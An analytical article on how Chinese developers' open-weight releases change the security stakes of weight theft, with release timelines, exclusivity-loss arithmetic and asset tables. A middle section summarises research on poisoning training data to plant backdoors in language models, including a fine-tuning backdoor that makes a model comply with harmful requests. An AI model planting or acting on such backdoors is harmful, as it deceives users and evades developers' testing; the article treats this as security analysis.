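# How open-weight release strategies change what Chinese AI developers must protect

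## Which Chinese models are downloadable, and which are not

Chinese AI developers commonly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, publishes its main language models this way, including R1, which made the company famous in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team has published many of its models but not all. The leading US developers mostly sell access to their strongest models without publishing the files.

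Whether a model can be downloaded affects what its developer has to guard. A thief who steals a private model gets something that may have cost a lot of money to train, while stealing a published model gains nothing because the file is already free. A company that publishes models may still need to protect newer models, training methods and data that it has not released. It is also unclear whether a company used to publishing its models could guard one well if it, or the Chinese state, decided to keep it private. Both points depend on what the company has released, which the usual label, "open-weight developer", does not reliably indicate.

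### What a download contains

A language model is a very long list of numbers, plus fixed rules for multiplying and adding them. Developers start with random numbers and adjust them over trillions of words of text until the model predicts the next word well. The final numbers are the model's *weights*, or parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion of them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, put the download at 865 gigabytes, or roughly half a byte per number, so the whole model would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it, but anyone with the file and enough machines can do it.

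A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers save many, and one product name can cover several. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its set-up guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists two public checkpoints of that model, one from the launch in September 2026 and a "weight update" from 17 October.

A model has *open weights* when anyone may download them. DeepSeek calls this "open source", which is a little loose, because programmers normally use that term for software whose source they can read, change and rebuild. Rebuilding a model would also take the training data, the full training code and a good deal of know-how, and a download usually includes none of these. On the page for its largest open model, Qwen describes the contents as "model weights and configuration files". The configuration files hold details, such as the number of layers, that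 software needs to load the weights correctly. The files also come with a licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence for V4, and Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for several of its smaller models. Both licences allow commercial use and modification.

With *hosted access*, the weights stay on the provider's computers. The user sends text through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) and gets back only the answer. The provider can change or withdraw the model at any time, while a downloaded copy stays as it is. In December 2025, DeepSeek (2025) offered V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 for hard reasoning problems, through an API address that expired after two weeks. The same announcement linked to the weights, so people can still run the model. When a cheaper model overtook V4-Pro in September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would send all V4-Pro requests to the newer model, but this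 did not affect copies already on other people's machines.

A downloadable model can also do less than the hosted product with nearly the same name. The open Qwen3.8 model accepts only text, always reasons at length before it answers, and handles about 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time without special settings. The hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, also accepts images, can answer without the long reasoning, handles a million tokens by default and has built-in tools. Qwen calls the hosted model "the official version based on" the open one. Alibaba did publish the weights of its flagship, as most news reports said, but the open model is not quite the same as the version its customers pay for.

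DeepSeek has also published some of the software that turns its weights into a service for millions of people. On 2 December 2026 it released DeepInfer, the code with which it runs V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute told Cui Shuang (崔爽, 2026), in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, that this was core code proven in production, but that DeepSeek had not yet published everything a complete live service needs. Among the missing parts were components of the system that stores earlier computations for reuse across machines, and of the one that spreads requests between copies of the model. These parts mainly affect speed and cost. In the live service Cui describes, DeepSeek could reuse stored work for 97.2% of the input. An outsider with the same weights and a worse cache would have to pay to compute much of that again.

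### The release record

The table below covers the main DeepSeek releases since R1 and the Qwen releases that best show how Alibaba divides its models. In the names, "B" stands for a billion parameters and "T" for a trillion. Most large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and the number after "A" shows how many.

| Developer | Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | R1 | Open |
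| DeepSeek | December 2025 | V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | Open |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash (preview) | Open |
| DeepSeek | August 2026 | V4-Pro (general release) | Open |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | V4.1-Flash; new checkpoint in October | Open |
| Alibaba | July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder; new version of Qwen3-235B-A22B | Open |
| Alibaba | September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| Alibaba | September 2025 | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and Qwen3-Omni | Open |
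| Alibaba | Spring 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| Alibaba | April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| Alibaba | April 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Open |
| Alibaba | Mid-2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, as the text-only Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Alibaba | August to October 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open |
| Alibaba | November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
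| Alibaba | December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open |

DeepSeek (2026) says on its website, "We develop and open-source frontier LLMs" (large language models), and its releases so far fit that description, including the largest. Willison thought V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model when it appeared, ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 with 1.1 trillion parameters and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 with 754 billion. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) records that the August version came out through the API first and the weights followed. V4.1-Flash is also downloadable, again under the MIT licence, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. DeepSeek has said that a larger model, V4.1-Pro, is coming, but it was not on the company's list of releases as of 13 November, so outsiders cannot yet be sure that its weights will be public.

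Alibaba began its Max line, the top tier of Qwen, in January 2025. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it then offered those models only through its API and chat app, while publishing the weights of smaller ones. In September 2025, for example, it launched the closed, trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max alongside two open models that could handle images, audio or video. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba kept more of its models closed. *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reported that Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, although the predecessor of Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, had been open. In April, Claw Times, a minor news site, described the same split between the proprietary Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which was free to download. Qwen3.7-Max was also closed,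 according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

Alibaba kept its Max models closed until August 2026, when Qwen announced that "for the first time" it was bringing a Max-class model, Qwen3.8-Max, to open release. Alibaba launched its successor, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without open weights and promised smaller versions soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). On 4 December, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of one of them under Apache 2.0. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents the closed launch as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba had released some earlier flagships openly outside the Max line, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only open model within it, so Qwen4-Max looks more like a return to Alibaba's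 usual practice.

For most of Alibaba's history, the company has published its small models and kept its large ones closed. But the downloadable Qwen3.8 model and the closed Qwen4-Max both have 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba released them about three months apart. An outsider could not have told from the company, product line and model size which of the two Alibaba would publish. "Open-weight" therefore describes a release better than it describes a company. Since mid-November 2026, Alibaba has had one very large model that anyone can download and another of the same nominal size that it has strong commercial reasons to keep from outsiders. Z.ai has also published GLM-5.1 but sold GLM-5-Turbo only as a closed model.

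### Why companies publish, and why they withhold

The newsletter ChinaTalk traces Chinese developers' use of open weights to the period after ChatGPT, when their models were worse than the best American ones but won users and attention abroad because people could download them. DeepSeek's success then led other Chinese developers to spend 2025 trying to match it with open models of their own. ChinaTalk argues that it is easier to get people excited about a free model than a paid one that nobody wants.

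DeepSeek itself gives more public-spirited reasons. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarises a December 2026 policy document in which the company argued that open distribution speeds up academic research, helps the economy innovate and lets outsiders inspect how models behave. These reasons are compatible with the commercial ones, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each one matters to the company. Publishing probably also helps with hiring, since researchers tend to like working on things that other researchers can see and use.

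Reputation may also explain why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max, its only open Max model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Moonshot and Z.ai took turns leading the open-weight rankings while Alibaba kept its best models private. Opening Qwen3.8-Max put Alibaba back in that contest. This motive is a guess based on timing, but it fits how Alibaba designed the release, giving away the weights and selling the more capable version.

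That design suggests that developers also publish models to sell cloud services. Few people who download a model with 2.4 trillion parameters own the machines to run it. Qwen recommends its API on the download page and directs anyone who does not want to maintain their own hardware to Qwen Cloud. DeepSeek ends its V4.1-Flash notice by inviting readers planning a deployment with 2,000 graphics processors to get in touch. The free download is partly an advertisement, although it is unclear how many downloaders become customers.

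Releasing a model's weights advertises the developer, but under a permissive licence any other cloud company can run the same weights and sell access to them. That company has no training costs to recover, so it can charge little more than the cost of running the model, and the developer has to come close to that price or offer something extra. The developer of a closed model faces no competing seller of that model. According to Stan, Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for its closed Qwen4-Max. A customer who thinks that is too much can switch to a different model but cannot get Qwen4-Max more cheaply from a company that downloaded it.

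ChinaTalk attributes the closed releases of spring 2026 mainly to Chinese developers' need for money. They have far less funding than their American competitors. By the newsletter's figures, Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, while the Chinese state had only begun to support the developers directly. ChinaTalk argues that small open models help developers find customers overseas but will not earn enough to pay for giant data centres.

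The argument is plausible, and Alibaba does have revenue at stake. Its AI-related products brought in 17.92 billion yuan, about $2.67 billion, between July and September 2026, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). That figure does not separate closed models from open ones, however, so it is not evidence that withholding models is profitable. Later releases also fit the argument only in part. DeepSeek published V4 within weeks, under much the same financial pressure as everyone else. Alibaba opened its most capable model in August, in the middle of the supposed turn to closed source, then kept the next one closed. The need for revenue gives every Chinese developer a standing reason to withhold its best model, but how often developers act on it seems to depend on the company and on what its competitors have just released.

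The government may also gain a say in which models can be downloaded. China's commerce ministry has drafted export rules for frontier models, although Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, expect automatic approval for open-source technology. ChinaTechNews reports that under DeepSeek's December policy, a model approved for release as a hosted service still needs a second approval before anyone can download it.

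## How publishing weights changes the harm from their theft

A developer that will publish a model next week loses much less if the model is stolen today than a developer that plans to keep its model private. The *harm from theft* here means the loss a theft causes beyond what the developer's own release would cause. For weights that are already public, such as those of V4-Pro, this harm is about zero. An intruder on DeepSeek's servers might also copy other things, but the harm from those thefts would be counted separately.

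### What exclusivity is worth

For the developer, most of the harm comes from no longer being the only holder. The *exclusivity period* is the time during which only the developer has a model's weights. Roughly:

harm to the developer ≈ daily value of exclusive possession × days of exclusivity left

The daily value of exclusivity is the extra money a developer earns each day because nobody else can run the model or build on it. This is less than the model's daily revenue, because a developer can keep selling hosted access after publishing the weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do. The remaining days of exclusivity are counted from the theft until the developer publishes the weights or the model stops being worth selling, whichever comes first.

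Suppose exclusive access to a model's weights is worth $1 million a day to its developer, and the model has a commercial life of 180 days. If a thief copies the weights on the first day, the theft costs the developer at most $10 million if it publishes them on day 10, and up to $180 million if it never publishes them. A theft two days before publication would cost about $2 million, and a theft the day after would cost nothing.

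These figures are upper limits, because a thief rarely destroys all the value of exclusivity. An intelligence agency that runs a stolen model for its own analysts may not take any customers from the developer. A rival needs enough machines to serve the model and has to hide where it came from. A thief who posts the weights online probably does the most commercial damage, because that ends the exclusivity period for everyone at once.

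The example also assumes that a model is worth the same every day, but most models are probably worth more when they are new. If the daily value instead falls in a straight line from $1 million to zero over the 180 days, a theft can cost a developer that never publishes at most $90 million, and publishing on day 10 cuts this to about $9.7 million. That is a reduction of 89%, compared with 94% if the value is constant. The choice of assumption matters more if the developer waits longer. Publishing on day 90 removes half of the possible loss if the value is constant, but only a quarter if it falls. A developer therefore gets most of the security benefit of publishing only if it publishes early. The next section covers how long DeepSeek and Alibaba have waited.

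A developer may also not know yet whether it will publish, as Alibaba's changes of course with its Max models suggest. If the developer in the example, with its constant $1 million a day, is 90% sure of publishing on day 10 and otherwise never will, the expected limit on its loss is 0.9 × $10 million + 0.1 × $180 million, or $27 million. That is nearly triple the $10 million limit if it were certain to publish on day 10. If someone steals the model early and leaks it, the developer can no longer choose to keep it to itself.

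### Licences, larger siblings and dangerous thieves

The definition is easy to apply to a model released under a permissive licence such as MIT, but other licences forbid some uses, such as commercial ones. Stealing a model after its release under such a licence still gains a thief nothing, because anyone willing to break the terms could download it instead. The developer loses money when someone breaches the licence, but legal action protects against that better than server security does. A theft before release does more harm, but the developer loses only the exclusivity it would have had until publication. It can still sue companies that use the model without paying, however they got it.

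The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* is from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which takes part in a yearly index of how much AI companies disclose. Its scoring rules allow a model to count as having open weights even if the developer bars some countries from downloading it, as long as the developer says so. Someone in an excluded country would gain something from a stolen copy, but probably not much, because any permitted downloader could pass the file on.

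Alibaba usually publishes small models and withholds a large one, so the harm from theft has to be worked out separately for each set of weights. Releasing Qwen4-35B-A3B made that model pointless to steal but barely changed the harm from a theft of the closed Qwen4-Max. Some customers may now use the free model instead of paying for Qwen4-Max, which would slightly lower the large model's daily value.

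The two models may also be linked by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make small models. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Alibaba made six of its smaller Qwen3 models this way in 2025. Each small model first learned from answers that a larger one had written. It then wrote its own answers, and Alibaba adjusted its weights to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the larger model's. The larger models in that case had open weights, so there was nothing to steal. If the larger model is private, stealing its weights gives a thief more than one product, because the thief could also use them to train a whole family of smaller models. API customers can train on a model's answers too, but they usually see few or none of the underlying probabilities.

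The formula works worst when the thief wants to hurt people and has no interest in competing with the developer. Suppose a thief steals a model that is very good at finding software flaws ten days before its publication. The thief can search hospital or bank software for flaws while the people who maintain it have no comparable tool. The developer might lose no money, but the harm from theft could still be large, because it includes any damage to other people that would not have happened if everyone had received the model on the same day. This damage depends on the thief's head start and may have little to do with the commercial value of those ten days. If the developer was already selling hosted access, the defenders could use the model too, and the thief's main advantage is that no provider can watch what they do or close their account.

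Publishing a model also gives it to people who will misuse it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro were brittle. Developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. This misuse results from the release, so it does not count as harm from theft, and low harm from theft does not show that publishing a model was safe. If a model is too dangerous to publish at all, the harm from its theft should be measured against no release, so all the damage a thief does with it counts.

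### Tampering before release

Security specialists distinguish *confidentiality*, which means keeping outsiders from reading something, from *integrity*, which means keeping them from altering it. Publishing weights ends the need to keep them confidential but makes their integrity more important, because an altered file can end up on thousands of machines and the developer cannot recall it.

An intruder with access to a developer's systems could alter a checkpoint before release or ruin an expensive training run. Outsiders may be able to alter a model without breaking in by *poisoning* its training data, which means planting material there to change how the finished model behaves. Often the aim is to create a *backdoor*, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain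 the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, which is how researchers used to measure poisoning. If it does, large models are hard to poison, because even 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could supply. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. It used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of computing power, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents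 into each of these data sets and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the rise was above 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the text would have had to plant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

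Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share when they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, so one dishonest contractor might be enough to plant a backdoor, although the team notes that nobody has closely studied how practical this would be.

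It is unclear how far these results apply to the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba release. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, which are about 57 and 138 times as many as in the experiment's largest data set. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale, where they would make up about three in every hundred million of V3's tokens. The experiment also used simple backdoors that are easy to measure. The team did not check whether a backdoor planted early would survive the later training that every commercial model goes through. In the Pythia runs, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

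Even so, the finding weakens the argument that a data set's great size protects it. Both developers take much of their text from sources that outsiders can write to. DeepSeek describes V3's main training data as ordinary web pages and e-books, and it noticed that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It does not seem to have wanted them there, so text that a developer did not choose can get into its training data. Encrypting the finished weights would not prevent poisoning, because the poisoned text gets in months earlier. Developers have to filter their data and record where it came from, whether or not they plan to publish the model.

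### Counterfeits and altered copies after release

Publishing weights does let outsiders look for tampering in a way they can't with a closed model. According to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and found no backdoors or weaknesses specific to its country of origin. This result is mildly reassuring, though such a search cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody has guessed.

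Once a model is public, users also have to worry about whether they have the real one. The best-documented case involving DeepSeek is small. On 29 January 2025, nine days after the release of R1, someone uploaded two packages named "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of add-on code for the Python programming language. They looked like tools for connecting other software to DeepSeek. Positive Technologies, the security company that found them, reported in *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* that they collected information about the user and the computer, along with stored settings that often include passwords and access keys.

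The first package went up at 15:52 UTC and the second at 16:13. PyPI's administrators blocked both at 16:21, after Positive Technologies reported them, and had deleted them by 16:42. By then there had been 222 downloads, 117 of them from the United States. The number of victims was probably much lower, because some of the downloads came from programs that automatically copy everything on PyPI, and the theft began only when a user ran the package's command. Positive Technologies called the attack relatively harmless. SecurityWeek's *Developers Targeted With Malware Disguised as DeepSeek Package* reports that another security company, ESET, found a fake DeepSeek website whose download button installed malware.

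Both attackers used DeepSeek's name while many people were looking for its software. They did not need access to the company's systems, so better security there would not have stopped them. Neither case involved altered weights, but both show how quickly a popular release attracts counterfeits, and they make fake or altered weights easy to imagine.

Altered weights are common, and most are legitimate. Gradient Flow notes that dozens of modified versions can appear on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, soon after a major release. Few people check them all. Users therefore need to know which copy of a model they have. Even official files can be confusing, as with the two checkpoints of V4.1-Flash.

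A developer can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the model file, so that users can confirm their copy matches the original. Changing even one of the model's numbers changes the code. The check works only if the original file was clean and the published code is genuine, and an intruder who took over the developer's account on a download site could replace both. The account's password and any keys the developer uses to sign its files are therefore still worth protecting after the weights are public.

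### What DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of what companies disclose about how they build their models. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer discloses how much data it used. DeepSeek scored 32 for R1 and Alibaba scored 26 for Qwen3, against an average of 41 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). These scores do not cover the models of 2026.

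The table gives the scores for the areas closest to data, computing power and model design.

| Area | Questions | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its data | 12 | 17% | 17% | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 5 | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Computing power | 9 | 44% | 11% | 26% |
| Design of the model | 4 | 75% | 75% | 38% |

Both companies are fairly open about their models, since anyone who downloads them can see most of the design in the configuration files. They disclose much less about the data. Each states how much text it used and which models produced its synthetic training data, but not its main public or licensed sources or the proportions of different languages and subjects.

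DeepSeek and Alibaba differ most in what they disclosed about computing power. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, and that turning V3 into R1 took roughly another 147,000. It did not report how much computing power it used for experiments and failed attempts. For Qwen3, Alibaba disclosed only that the computing power came from its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud. It did not give the type or number of chips.

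DeepSeek and Alibaba both describe the stages of training and what each stage was for, but neither published the code an outsider would need to repeat them. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM had released such code. IBM also publishes its weights and scored 95 overall, so an open-weight developer can disclose nearly everything, but DeepSeek and Alibaba chose not to. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies in general stay quiet because copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and because some companies probably see their computing power as a competitive advantage.

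The index is imperfect evidence about security because it measures what companies have made public. A company may leave something out because it is valuable or because nobody has written it down. Seven of the other companies submitted their own reports, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. For those two, the researchers searched public documents in Chinese and English. They also sent the companies draft scores to correct. The researchers could still have missed something, though two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time across all the companies.

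One question is whether the developer discloses how it prevents the theft or unauthorised release of its weights. Eight of the 13 companies do. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not, according to their reports from Stanford CRFM. A company could also have earned the point by stating that it took no such measures, so outsiders cannot tell from the two companies' silence whether their protection is strong, weak or absent. This hardly matters for weights that are already public, but it also means outsiders cannot judge how well Alibaba protects Qwen4-Max.

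### Which assets still need secrecy

The table below applies the definition of harm to what a thief might steal from a developer that has published one model or is about to. "Removes" means the thief would gain almost nothing, and "reduces" means the thief would gain less than if the developer had kept the model private. The entries cover only secrecy, but all of these assets still need protection against alteration.

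| Asset | Effect of publication on the need for secrecy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the published model | Removes | Anyone can download the same file |
| Design and configuration of the published model | Removes | Users need these details to run the weights |
| The same weights shortly before release | Reduces | Only the remaining days of exclusivity are at stake, plus any head start for misuse |
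| Earlier checkpoints of the published model | Reduces | The finished version is public, but earlier ones may show how training went |
| Weights of a newer or larger withheld model | Leaves | Publishing one model does not publish another |
| Training recipe: data mixture, settings, code and know-how | Reduces | Technical reports describe the stages, but the code and many details stay private |
| Training data | Leaves | A download does not normally include it, and the developer can use it again for the next model |
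| Compute arrangements: which chips, how many, where and on what terms | Leaves | Weights reveal little about them, although DeepSeek has chosen to disclose some |
| Software for running the live service | Leaves | It is separate from the weights, although DeepSeek has published parts of its own |
| Users' chats, uploaded files and payment records | Leaves | They belong to the hosted service and have nothing to do with the download |
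| Signing keys and passwords for download sites | Leaves | Whoever holds them can replace the genuine file |

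## Checkpoints that have not been released

Even a developer that publishes every finished model holds checkpoints that nobody else can download. Their value to a thief depends mainly on how finished they are and whether the developer intends to publish them.

### What a thief would gain

A copy of the next model stolen partway through training saves the thief some computing power but is not yet a product. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all 2,048 chips ran without a break. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million. A thief with the halfway checkpoint would have saved up to $2.8 million but still needed data, machines and good engineers to finish the job. The copy would probably have seemed worse than it was, because models often improve sharply near the end of a run, when developers usually make smaller adjustments to the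 model.

Training checkpoints are also awkward to steal because they are so large. A checkpoint from which training can resume holds a more precise copy of the weights, along with running averages that the training program uses to calculate the next adjustment. At a plausible eight bytes per parameter, a checkpoint for a model the size of V4-Pro would take up 12.8 terabytes, about 15 times as much as the public download. A thief could take only the weights, but further training would then go less smoothly at first.

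Someone who steals a finished model awaiting release can use it immediately, but everyone else will have it within a week or two. Until then, the thief has the head start for misuse described in the previous section, and a rival could test the model privately and adjust its own launch. However, the developer may still change its mind about publishing. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. During such a dispute, nobody at the company knows how long a finished checkpoint will have to stay secret.

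A withheld flagship such as Qwen4-Max is the most obvious target for theft. It works, customers pay for it, and no scheduled release of its weights limits how long a stolen copy stays valuable. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that Alibaba would open the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models in turn, which suggests that it plans to keep Qwen4-Max closed.

Publishing the small models may make the large one easier to use if someone steals it. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, describes the small model as a scaled-down version of the flagship's architecture (its fixed rules for combining weights) and lists six popular programs that supported the small model on the day of release. Someone who steals a closed model's weights normally has to reconstruct those rules or steal the code as well, but a thief with Qwen4-Max's weights could start from free,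 tested software and would probably have to change only the sizes and a few details.

Some developers also train a large model mainly to teach smaller ones. Meta did this with Llama 4 Behemoth, an unpublished model of about two trillion parameters that it used to train the Llama 4 models it published in April 2025. A thief could use such a teacher to train small models, and might also get a better model than any the developer offers to the public. The developer's loss is less clear. If the teacher is too expensive to run as a service, it earns nothing directly, and its value to the developer lies in the next few models it can help train.

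The last kind of checkpoint is one saved before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or reduced its dangerous abilities. It may be worth no more commercially than the published version, but it could do more damage if misused.

### From hosted launch to download

The gap between a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights is the easiest part of the exclusivity period to measure. The table covers the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Tencent (maker of Hy4).

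| Model | Hosted launch | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | With the hosted launch | None |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | August 2026 (text-only version) | About 10 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | Planned by 4 November 2026 | Up to 11 days, if on time |
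| Hy4 flash | 16 November 2026 | 18 November 2026 | 2 days |
| Qwen4-Max | 11 November 2026 (limited preview) | Not by 4 December 2026 | At least 23 days |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Later than the weights | 4 December 2026 | None |

The dates for Kimi K3 come from Cheung and Wang, who note that Moonshot uploaded the weights a day early. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* gives 17 July as the launch date, which would make the gap ten days. The difference is perhaps due to time zones. The two-day gap for Hy4 flash comes from TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026), and the preview date for Qwen4-Max from its *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

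DeepSeek has often released a model's weights as soon as it made the model available to use, though the August 2026 version of V4-Pro was an exception. In November 2024, the company also put an early reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on its website without offering a download. It published R1 two months later.

When a developer did publish a large model after its hosted launch, it usually waited less than two weeks. In the previous section's example, a wait that short removes about nine-tenths of the possible loss. Qwen4-Max is the exception, because it has had its hosted launch but is still unpublished.

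The days before publication may also be worth less than a developer's sales suggest. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. A rival with stolen weights and spare machines could have served some of the customers Moonshot was turning away, and Moonshot would have lost little revenue in the short run, though exclusivity may still have helped it keep its prices up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company use computing capacity that others have built, so Moonshot had a reason to publish them soon after launch.

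### Exposure before launch

A thief can steal a valuable checkpoint before the hosted launch, at any point from the later weeks of training through fine-tuning and testing. If a developer has a nearly finished model 30 days before launch and publishes the weights ten days after launch, it must protect the model for 40 days, though outsiders see only the ten days between launch and publication. A thief could be using the model during the first 30 days, before the developer earns anything from it.

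Outsiders rarely learn when a developer had a usable checkpoint, but the Qwen4 and Hy4 releases give some clues. On 26 August 2026, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) reported on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Alibaba presented as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Qwen4-Max's limited preview came 77 days later. Alibaba had therefore settled much of the design by August, and was probably training large Qwen4 models for at least part of those 77 days. The design was already public, so the remaining secrets during that period were the weights and how Alibaba was training them.

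Tencent's Hy4 allows a rough estimate of how much better an unreleased checkpoint was than the free version. AsiaOne's *Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks* (2026) reported that Tencent put a preview of Hy4, with 770 billion parameters, on Hugging Face on 28 August and released the final model 68 days later, on 4 November. Tencent said that Hy4's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.95% in the preview to 7.2%, and that errors from unsupported assumptions had fallen from 23.1% to 5.6%. The final model could also interpret images and operate a computer, both firsts for the Hy line. These are Tencent's own tests, but they suggest that a thief inside its systems in late October would have got a noticeably better model than the free preview, though not a vastly better one.

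The final Hy4 was not downloadable at launch either. Reuters called it open-source on 4 November, but Tencent promised in its announcement to release the weights "in the coming days". A news report of an open release therefore does not prove that the weights are already public.

Testing exposes a model to more people before launch, but not all of them need the weights. In a blind test, Tencent had 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, compare Hy4 with other models. They presumably saw only its answers and so could not have leaked the weights. Developers who adapt their software to a new model may need more than answers. Faisal notes that support for Qwen4-35B-A3B was ready on the first day, although volunteers usually take weeks to support a new model. Alibaba had probably worked with some of these developers in advance. It may have given them the real weights,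 or only the architecture and a small dummy model. Copies on rented machines, which a later section covers, further increase the number of people who may have access.

### Removing attack skills

In late 2026, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each announced that they had limited what a new model could do for hackers. Moonshot was first, on 24 October. According to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks that reward the model for succeeding). The company kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

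Tencent followed on 4 November with Hy4. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered out material on writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), reverse engineering and penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Tencent called the remaining material "defensive security data". According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), the company's security staff then tested Hy4 and found no sign of an increased risk that people would use it for hacking.

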